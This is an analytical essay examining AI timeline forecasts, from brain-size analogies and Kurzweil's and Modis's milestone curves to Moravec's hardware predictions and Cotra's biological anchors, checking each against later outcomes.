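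Recent AI provides a rough check on another possible conclusion, that brain size alone separated humans from apes. Training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, so it quadruples every ten months, and a fourfold increase is about the whole growth of the hominin brain. Compute has quadrupled repeatedly since 2020, but these increases have not each produced a gap like the one between apes and humans. Training compute is not a close counterpart to brain size, so the check is only rough. It counts against size as a general explanation, but not against Yudkowsky's view that algorithms mattered more.

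AI Impacts records Hanson asking for two things that would change his mind: examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and evidence of an important architectural difference between human and primate brains. He also proposed experiments that vary a program's architecture separately from the effort its makers put into the details. A better architecture that improved performance by 10% would hardly affect his forecasts, but one that improved it by a factor of 10 or 100 would allow one developer to get far ahead of the others.

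Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers comes close to such an experiment. By extrapolation, the change of architecture accounts for the largest share of a several-thousandfold gain. That is evidence for large innovations, though the benefit built up over years as developers trained bigger models. The new architecture also did not leave one company far ahead, because its inventors published the design and others adopted it.

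A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* had made the same point about copying. Chimpanzees could not acquire the hominins' improvements, the commenter argued, because species do not exchange genes, but human groups imitate one another's inventions. Yudkowsky replied that a human could not install a better cortical algorithm. That is a reason to expect AIs to outpace humans, but it does not show that one AI would outpace all the others.

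### Sutskever's slide

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared hominin evolution with AI in a 2024 talk at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Sutskever argued that pre-training as the field knew it would end because the supply of text was not growing as fast as computing power.

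One of Sutskever's slides plotted the brain mass of animals against their body mass. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post about the talk, describes a straight line for animals in general and a steeper one for hominins. Sutskever took the steeper line as a precedent, since evolution had produced more than one way of scaling and AI researchers had so far found only the first.

Both axes of such a graph are logarithmic, so the power of body mass P to which brain mass E is proportional appears as the slope b of the line. Between any two points the slope is

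b = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln(P₂/P₁)

Suppose brain mass triples while body mass rises by half. The slope is then ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7, far above the two-thirds in the standard rule for animals in general. If body mass rises by only a fifth, the same brain growth gives a slope of about 6. If body mass doesn't change, the line is vertical. A steep slope can therefore result from bodies growing very little, and it does not measure how fast brains grew or how much they improved.

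The graph shows that a lineage can depart from the usual relation between brain and body size. But Püschel and colleagues found no connection between brain size and body mass within hominin species. The steep line may therefore appear only because both brains and bodies became larger over time, and it probably does not describe a rule by which larger hominins grew larger brains.

A scaling law in machine learning relates a model's error to its size or to the data or compute used to train it, but neither axis of Sutskever's graph measures performance. The change the graph shows is more like a company starting to spend a larger share of its budget on computers. The precedent is therefore an analogy for finding a new method, and it does not show what the method would be, when researchers would find it or how much it would improve AI.

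### Smooth indices and sudden scores

In 2025 and 2026, indices that combine many tests of AI rose fairly steadily, while scores on some individual tests went from near zero to near the maximum in about a year or less. These patterns are compatible. Suppose that a system with ability A answers questions of difficulty D correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A−D)))

where s describes how sharply success depends on ability. Let A rise by one unit every year. On a test with s = 1, the score takes 5.9 years to go from 5% to 95%. With s = 6, as might happen if all the questions need much the same skill, it takes just under a year. Ability grows at exactly the same rate in both cases.

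A system's ability to do useful work can change suddenly for a similar reason. If a task has ten steps and every one must succeed, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky can cite this kind of case, Christiano for the gradual improvement in each step and Yudkowsky for the sudden change in what the system can do.

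The steadiness of an index also depends partly on how its makers construct it. Averaging many tests hides jumps on any one of them, and the makers choose the units, as with Elo points and odds. Developers made steady gains over time while rapidly increasing their spending, so the curve would look less impressive plotted against spending. Whether progress is plotted against time or another measure also affects how people judge single breakthroughs. Hanson recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo was well ahead of the trend in Go over time, but on trend once the analyst allowed for its computing power.

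Programming assistants offer some support to each side. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex was surprisingly capable when it appeared, while Christiano thought it was not yet useful and expected a long series of slightly better versions. Those versions followed, and assistants became ordinary working tools, much as Christiano had predicted. Yet high scores have not always meant broad ability. Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, the systems whose index scores have risen steadily may still lack the ability Yudkowsky considered decisive in humans, and their progress so far cannot show how suddenly AI would gain it.

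Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around the institutions that slow the use of new technology, so years of steady growth would not count against his forecast. Christiano's forecast is easier to refute because it fails if world output doubles within one year without first doubling over four years.

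## Putting life and computers on a single curve

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil put the origin of life, the evolution of humans and the invention of the computer on one chart, instead of dividing the growth rate of computers by that of brains. He treated these events as stages of a single accelerating process. He expected it to lead to the Singularity, his name for a time around 2045 when machines far more intelligent than people transform human life. Hanson's growth modes cover some of the same history, but each has its own steady doubling time.

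Each point on Kurzweil's chart represents an event. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so moving the same distance along either one always multiplies the time by the same factor. The points fall close to a straight line, from billions of years on both axes down to decades.

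Kurzweil (2006) explained the line by arguing that each capability produced by evolution helps produce the next stage, so each stage takes less time than the last. By his account, the main animal body plans took ten million years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took a few hundred thousand, and the first stage of technology, including fire and stone tools, took tens of thousands. He inferred that technology continues biological evolution along the same line.

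### How the choice of events produces the line

Suppose a list contains events at 1,000 million, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago. The gaps between them are 900 million, 90 million and 9 million years. On Kurzweil's axes, the points form a straight line, whatever the events were.

More generally, if each event is q times as long ago as the next, an event at time t before the present has a gap after it of

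gap = t − t/q = t · (1 − 1/q)

The gap is always the same fraction of t, so plotting the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of t gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), gives this derivation and suggests that real lists look this way because their makers want to cover an immense period and also include recent events, so they spread their choices evenly over powers of ten. Someone in 1600 would have listed many great events of the previous century, which a list maker today might reduce to "the Reformation".

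The spacing doesn't have to be exact. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled the lists that Kurzweil used. His *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) gives the 28 milestones he derived from them, from the Big Bang to the Internet. Of the 27 gaps, 26 are between 35% and 75% of the age of the event before them, and the last is 90%. This variation hardly shows on a chart covering more than eight powers of ten.

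The present also has a special place on the chart because the horizontal axis counts back from it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a writer who agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines noticed that the line stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil's book appeared. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that this one shows only that change has accelerated in the past. By his own account, then, the chart cannot date the Singularity. For forecasts he used charts with ordinary calendar time, such as one of how quickly people adopt new communication technologies.

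An analyst can instead estimate from the data when the gaps would shrink to zero. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, reports a best-fitting date of 2029 for the series that Kurzweil and Modis used. In its equation, each gap is about half the time remaining until 2029, so milestones should have followed the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Modis counts only one, the arrival of AI in 2023. The fitted date depends almost entirely on the last few events, because moving it by 30 years makes no visible difference to a gap of a million years.

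History may still have accelerated. The blogger who derived the straight line thought population growth explained much of the recent crowding of events, with roughly two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. Testing for acceleration would require counting events by a rule that treats old and recent ones alike.

### Fourteen lists and a cow

To answer the charge that he had picked points to fit the line, Kurzweil combined fourteen lists of events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He said that most of the people who compiled them had not been writing about acceleration. The lists gave different dates for some events, such as the beginnings of farming and language, but together their events still formed a straight line.

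The lists were not independent. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) explained that all of them came from two of his own articles. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one list without dates, and Modis had added the dates himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve lists had heavily influenced both, as his articles had made clear. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

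Even fully independent lists would answer only the charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself. If list makers generally spread events over powers of ten, every list will produce a similar line. The same problem affects the work of Alexander Panov, who reached very similar conclusions in 2003 using entirely different sources, according to the *Journal of Big History* article.

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of biological events. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he pointed out that a cow's ancestry can be divided into groups much like the mammals, primates and humans on Kurzweil's chart, and that cows and humans share most of their evolutionary history. Myers asked whether cows had also been heading for the Singularity, and whether they still were.

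Modis's list shows what Myers had in mind. Four consecutive milestones include the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans. A zoologist interested in cattle could instead list stages in the evolution of the cow. Kurzweil could reply that only the human lineage built computers, but events chosen because they led to computers can't be evidence that evolution was heading there. Modis accepts that his list is human-centred and argues that the human point of view is the one that counts. That may be reasonable for a history of humanity, but it's a weak basis for a law of all evolution.

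Using a physical measurement would avoid the need to choose which events to plot. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal, 2008) describes one based on energy flow, but microprocessors score about 100,000 times higher than brains on it, so it is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Running a doubling law back before the Earth

In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) took a measured quantity, genome size, and projected its growth backwards. They counted only functional DNA that does not repeat other DNA, because some single-celled organisms have far more total DNA than humans. They measured it in base pairs, the units that carry the genetic code.

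Sharov and Gordon's graph plots genome size against date of first appearance for five groups: cells without a nucleus, cells with one, worms, fish and mammals. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, with genome size doubling every 376 million years. Sharov and Gordon compared this with Moore's law, using a doubling time of 18 months for computers. By these figures, computers improve about 250 million times as fast as genomes grew, a ratio 25 times Moravec's.

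They then extended the line back to a single base pair, which gave an origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth through space.

This date depends on the doubling time staying the same for billions of years before the first data point. A simple bacterium has about 500,000 base pairs, which is 19 doublings from a single base pair. To fit those doublings into the 500 million years after the Earth cooled, genomes would have had to double every 26 million years, about 14 times as fast as on the graph.

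The biologists Eugene Koonin and Michael Galperin had suggested that early evolution was this fast because the first organisms had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon answered that early life was more likely to evolve slowly, because it had no accurate way of copying itself and no chemistry for making its own building blocks. They also considered punctuated equilibrium, the idea that species change in short bursts between long periods of stability. They argued that this pattern describes how bodies change over millions of years and does not rule out steady growth over billions of years in the functions encoded in genomes. No genomes survive from the period before bacteria, so nobody can check either rate directly.

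The starting point matters less than the rate. If life began with a molecule equivalent to 1,000 base pairs instead of one, growth to the present would have taken ten fewer doublings, or about 3.7 billion fewer years. The origin would still be 6 billion years ago.

Sharov and Gordon's figures for other organisms create a bigger problem. They estimated a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of cells without a nucleus. The largest bacterial genome they knew of had 13 million base pairs, or 23.6 doublings from one. At 756 million years each, those doublings would take almost 18 billion years, longer than the paper's figure of 13.75 billion for the age of the universe. Bacterial genomes must therefore have grown faster earlier. Sharov and Gordon attributed the slowdown to limitations such as poor correction of copying errors. But if the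 rate can slow in one lineage, there is little reason to assume it was constant before any of the lineages existed.

Moore's law can be used to test this kind of backward projection, because the date of the first chip is known. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, or about 11 doublings from one. The number on Intel's processors then doubled about every two years. Projecting that rate back from 1971 puts the first chip in 1949, but Jack Kilby built it in 1958. The projected date is too early because growth was faster at first. Moore's original estimate, in 1965, was a doubling every year.

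Sharov and Gordon also extended their account to brains, language, books and computers. They put the current doubling time of human "functional complexity" at about 20 years, which is 19 million times shorter than the doubling time of genomes. But the two figures do not belong to one measured curve, because the quantity has changed from DNA to everything people know and can do.

### Replacing the exponential with an S-curve

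Modis accepts that milestones have become more frequent but does not expect this to continue. He argues that natural growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, when X is half of M. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, compares this curve with the exponential it resembles at first. When X has reached a fraction p of M, the exponential is higher than X by a fraction p/(1 − p). The difference is 1% when p is 1%, 11% when p is 10%, and 100% at the midpoint. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

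Modis's own examples illustrate the difficulty. An S-curve fitted to world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion. Another, fitted to population since the time of Christ, levels off at 1.75 trillion in about 2700, although Modis warned that this figure could be wrong by 75%. He also allowed for a second wave of growth in Internet use in poorer countries, but thought use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. More than 90% of people in both places now use the Internet.

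To fit milestones, Modis needed a quantity that rises and falls. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity added is then proportional to 1 divided by the gap, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much as one followed by a 100-year gap. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to these values, using each milestone's number in the list instead of its date. The two fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts:

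| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis wrote in 2024 that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast, and predicted the next for 2050 to 2052. His S-curve has done better than the exponential, but he also decides what counts as a milestone. He recalled a woman telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. He disagreed, but a forecaster who accepted Facebook and a few similar candidates could match some of the exponential's dates.

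The new forecast has little data behind it. Modis started from the domestication of fire and grouped 128 suggested events, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, into 14 milestones. By his account, the result depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which provide five gaps from which to estimate three constants. Modis also conceded that people remember recent events better, which could by itself make milestones seem more frequent towards the present. He thought this was unlikely to matter for the most important events.

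### An S-curve for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied S-curves to AI alone. They assumed that AI develops in waves, each with its own ceiling, and added the waves together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ measures how long it lasts. Jin and colleagues fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fit gave three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024 and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there was a theoretical breakthrough.

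The midpoint of the third wave is later than the last data point, so the predicted slowdown comes from the shape of the formula rather than from observed data. The wave model fitted much better than an exponential, scoring 168.6 against 443.7 on a measure that penalises extra constants, where lower is better. But a log-periodic power law, which physicists have used for financial bubbles that accelerate towards a critical date, scored almost the same, at 168.9. The total count therefore gives little reason to prefer a gradual slowdown to continued acceleration followed by a break. The wave model did better on separate counts for universities, companies and collaborations between them.

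It is too early to test the main forecast. A wave adds systems fastest at its midpoint, at a rate of aᵢ/(4wᵢ), which is 96 a year for the third wave. The fitted rate then falls to 93 a year in 2026, 65 in 2030 and 28 in 2035. The 3% decline by 2026 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation or from changes in which systems people consider well known.

Jin and colleagues also fitted single S-curves to AI papers on a preprint server, and the curve for computer vision is easier to check. Its midpoint is early 2022, which implies that the number of new papers a year would fall by more than half by mid-2026. Submissions to CVPR, the field's main conference, instead rose from about 8,000 in 2022 to 13,000 in 2025. Conference submissions are not preprints, but such a large rise makes the predicted fall unlikely.

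Indices that combine many tests of AI also have not shown a clear slowdown since 2024. This doesn't directly contradict the forecast, because a count of notable systems gives minor ones the same weight as major advances, and abilities could keep improving while developers released fewer notable systems. Jin and colleagues also expect a new wave to begin before the current one ends, as happened twice before. Rapid progress after 2040 would therefore fit their general model, as long as it came from a new kind of AI.

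## Forecasts from brain-sized computing and how they turned out

Moravec's forecasts are easier to test than a list of milestones, because he usually gave an amount of computing power, a price and a year. Fast enough hardware and human-level ability could arrive at different times, so the table has a separate score for each.

| Forecast | Hardware outcome | Ability outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s: a million MIPS for $1 million by about 1986 | about 18 years late | no human-level machine |
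| 1988: 10 trillion operations a second in a supercomputer by 2010 | several years early | no human-level machine |
| 1988: the same speed for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | early | none claimed for this date |
| 1998: 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 | reached in 2025, if one FLOP counts as one instruction | human-level robots not due until about 2040 |
| 1999–2000: general-purpose robots with 5,000 MIPS by about 2010 | early | no such robots on the market |

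Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also rose. In the early 1970s, he put it at about a trillion operations a second. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. Ten years later he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS.

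### The ten-year forecast

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec expected engineers to close a millionfold gap in about ten years. The price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1951 to $1 in 1960 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976, or roughly tenfold every five years. Mass markets for transistor radios and then pocket calculators had made prices fall faster for a time. He thought microprocessors in cars and household appliances would do the same.

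The forecast required a price of $1 per MIPS by about 1986. According to Moravec's 2004 account, a 1 MIPS workstation still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. His starting price was also too low because he counted only the parts. Complete $1,000 personal computers did not reach 1 MIPS until 1990. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million, a record low cost, and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. That is about 60 cents per million operations a second, so computing did not reach the price he expected in 1986 until about 2004.

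Moravec had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but by the end of the 1970s he no longer expected one. He thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about 20 years if AI received as much effort as nuclear weapons did. His hardware forecast was accurate. In December 1996 ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, passed a trillion operations a second, his 1970s estimate of the brain's computing power. But Sandia, a weapons laboratory, used the machine for nuclear simulations.

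### Counting instructions and counting arithmetic

The 1988 hardware forecasts were too cautious. Yudkowsky dates the first supercomputer with 10 trillion operations a second to 2008, but Moravec wrote in April 2004 that several already existed. In 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $700, the GTX 1080 Ti, that could do about 11 trillion operations a second.

Testing the 1998 forecast requires choosing whether to measure computing in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or FLOP (floating-point operations). An instruction is one step of a program, which might add two numbers, fetch a number from memory or decide which step comes next. A FLOP is always arithmetic. An early computer without circuits for fractions needed many instructions for one FLOP, while a modern graphics chip applies a single instruction to 32 sets of numbers at once.

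A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, would perform 320,000 MIPS, about a 300th of Moravec's target. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025 at a list price of $2,000, performs about 105 trillion FLOP per second, slightly more than the target if one FLOP counts as one instruction. Adjusted for inflation, its price is roughly the $1,000 Moravec had in mind in 1998.

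Counting FLOP is fair for edge detection, the task Moravec used as his yardstick, because it repeats the same arithmetic at millions of points. The count overstates speed for programs that constantly have to choose between different next steps. By this count, Moravec was right about speed when he predicted in a 1998 paper that cheap machines would have suitable hardware in the 2020s. But at his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, the machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and the card has about 32,000.

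Kurzweil's similar forecast failed. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) reports that Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The best home graphics card of 2023, which cost $1,600, was about 240 times too slow. Most of the difference from Moravec's result comes from Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed, which was 200 times Moravec's.

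### Abilities in a different order

Ordinary desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but most robots people were buying for their homes by then were single-purpose vacuum cleaners. Moravec had expected robots to gain a lizard's skills first, then a mouse's and a monkey's, and abstract reasoning only at the end. Instead, by 2026 language models could write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems, while robots still struggled with movements that a mouse finds easy. The 2040 date for human-level robots could still prove right, but AI has not retraced the evolution of vertebrates, and Moravec's belief that it would was his main reason for expecting intelligence to follow the hardware.

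### From running a brain to training one

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, listed four things needed to estimate when human-level hardware will arrive: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware matches the brain, and how much anyone will pay for it. Moravec had estimated these for a computer that runs a mind, but he left out the computing needed to train one, which for modern neural networks is far greater than the computing needed to run them. A medium-sized computer that can run the language model GPT-3 would need tens or hundreds of years to train it.

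Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, made training the basis of the forecast. She worked for Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, though she warned that her conclusions were not its institutional view. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander summarised her method, here in round numbers:

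1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Each passes on about one signal a second, worth about one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The plausible range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.
2. Engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's, so a machine may need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.
3. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, such a network has 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹.
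4. Trends in past AI projects suggest that training it takes about 10³⁰ FLOP if the network can learn from tasks lasting minutes. If it has to wait hours or years to find out whether it did well, training takes 10³³ or 10³⁶.

Cotra called this waiting time the horizon. She also made three estimates that do not start from neural networks. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up. The genome anchor treats the human genome as a network with 750 million parameters and a long horizon. The evolution anchor counts all the computing done by nervous systems over the history of animals.

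| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

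Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime figure in the table, but the model did not transform the world. Alexander thought people must be missing something, probably that a baby's brain is not a blank slate. After allowing for machines being less efficient, Cotra put the lifetime anchor nearer 10²⁸ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that in about 2027.

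### Working one anchor through to a year

The anchor with the most weight needs 10³³ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷, so training would have cost 10¹⁶ dollars, or ten quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years;
- the price of compute would halve every two and a half years;
- spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of national income.

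Taking two and a half years for algorithms gives these figures:

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³³ | 10¹⁷ | $10 quadrillion | a few million dollars |
| 2030 | 6 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $153 billion | $181 billion |

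The budget overtakes the cost just before 2040. Cotra's overall date was later because she gave each anchor a wide range and put some weight on the much larger requirements. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) rounds this median to about 2050 and puts the chance by 2036 at roughly 15%.

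Alexander tested the model by changing several assumptions at once. He moved weight between the anchors, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because faster algorithms bring the date forward while smaller budgets and slower price falls push it back. The small shift therefore doesn't show that the date is robust.

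### The computing done by evolution

The evolution anchor was meant as an extreme case. It covers the computation done by all animals, as Ahuja and Schmidt explain in their 2023 review of it, and the sum has three factors:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first factor is about 320 million years. Using Moravec's 550 million years since the first nervous systems would almost double the total. The other two factors assume that every animal is a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. At 2020 prices, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10²⁴ dollars. Published totals vary. Yudkowsky remembers someone calculating about 10⁴³ FLOP in 2006, and Alexander gave 10⁴¹ in 2022 but 10⁴⁵ in 2026.

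The figure counts only the computing done inside nervous systems. If engineers can search at least as well as blind evolution, that much computing should be enough to produce intelligence, so the figure looks like an upper limit. But anyone repeating the process on a computer would also have to simulate enough of the world animals lived in, including food, weather and predators.

Selection effects could raise the figure much further. People can ask how hard it was to evolve intelligence only on a planet where intelligence evolved. Suppose evolution on a planet like Earth performs C operations and has a probability p of producing a species like humans. The expected number of operations for one success is then

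C / p

If p is one in a million, the figure rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. The inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved would see the same history in their fossils whether p was one in two or one in a million, so Earth's record alone cannot rule out the larger figure.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who developed this argument in 2012, noted that abilities which evolved more than once are some evidence against extreme luck. Moravec had collected examples in 1978. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had only a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses became good at solving problems. In one film, an octopus finds a lobster in a bowl sealed with a cork, probes the bowl, returns to its lair several times, then comes out and pulls the cork.

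Humans would have been here to study octopuses even if octopuses had not become intelligent. Octopus intelligence therefore suggests that evolution can get from simple nerves to that level without extraordinary luck. The argument does not cover the origin of neurons, which may have happened only once, or the last step to human intelligence, since only one lineage on Earth has built computers.

### Yudkowsky's objection

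Yudkowsky thought that none of these totals could predict when human-level AI would arrive, however carefully anyone calculated them. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The power available is rising and the power required is falling, so the two will meet, but nobody can say when without knowing how much power is required.

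Yudkowsky argued that we can learn little from brains about how much computing human-level AI needs, because brains and machines use computation differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI becomes possible when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought that matching the brain's number of operations seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains use them.

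He did describe one difference in detail. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so when a person recognises a face in a fraction of a second, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. It compensates by doing billions of things at once, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps in a row. A machine that can do 1,000 steps in sequence can imitate one that does 1,000 at the same time, but the reverse is often impossible, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. Some tasks should therefore take a brain far more operations than a chip.

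Yudkowsky also argued that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because the estimate depends heavily on what one counts as computation. Moravec's 1978 estimate, for example, was about a hundred million times. A neuron could also waste energy while following an efficient algorithm.

He expected Cotra's date to be too late because researchers look for methods that need less computing, and knowledge rarely disappears. An estimate of the computing needed that assumes today's methods will therefore usually be too high. He mentioned Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away, but Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 had each chosen a date 22 years ahead, so the rule is only approximate.

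His own record was no better. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He mentions this in the essay but does not accept that it means nobody else could do better.

### Replies from Karnofsky and Alexander

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the report. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he had already explained that he valued it for limiting the range of plausible dates. He argued that if a brute-force method becomes affordable in 2050, someone will probably have used it by then or found something cheaper. Cotra had made this argument herself, but she treated her median as a central estimate because obstacles other than computing could also cause delays.

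The limit holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a greatly enlarged GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models went well past GPT-4, which is evidence against his prediction. But developers also added new training methods, so this progress does not show how far enlarging GPT alone would have gone.

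Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines were just approaching the brain's consumption, and if there were no better measure. These conditions were roughly true of computing but not of power. This answers the objection that matching operations is as arbitrary as matching watts, but it doesn't establish how many machine operations are equivalent to one brain operation.

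Karnofsky also thought Moravec had done well. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which was closer to Karnofsky's own estimate when he wrote, about 2060, than the view of most people, who dismissed the idea. Moravec was right to take the possibility seriously, but anyone who planned for human-level AI by 2010 would have been badly misled.

Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's side with a Victorian who wants to predict space travel and assumes that a ship must be as large as the Moon, because the Moon travels through space. Ships had reached 200 metres by 1858 and were doubling in length about every 18 years. Reaching 350 kilometres, Alexander's deliberately rough figure for the Moon, would take 10.8 doublings, so the Victorian predicts spaceships in 2052. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast fails because ships were not kept out of space by their size.

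Alexander still thought computing was a better guide than the length of a ship. Someone with enough computing could in theory rerun evolution, and better ideas reduce the computing that search needs, so ideas and computing can partly replace each other. Shulman also persuaded him that computing drives much of the progress in methods, because researchers with larger machines can try more ideas. The transformer fits this view well, since its advantage over older networks grew as computing increased.

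### Which inputs were wrong

In 2026, Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened, using a report card that John Crox had published in 2025 (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten). Crox was assessing Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms also applied to Cotra.

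| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures, used by Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Both together | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, although a billion-dollar training run sounded almost absurd to Alexander in 2022. Cotra did not account for developers training models for longer, which explains part of the difference between forecast and actual compute. Errors in the forecast about algorithms make up about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

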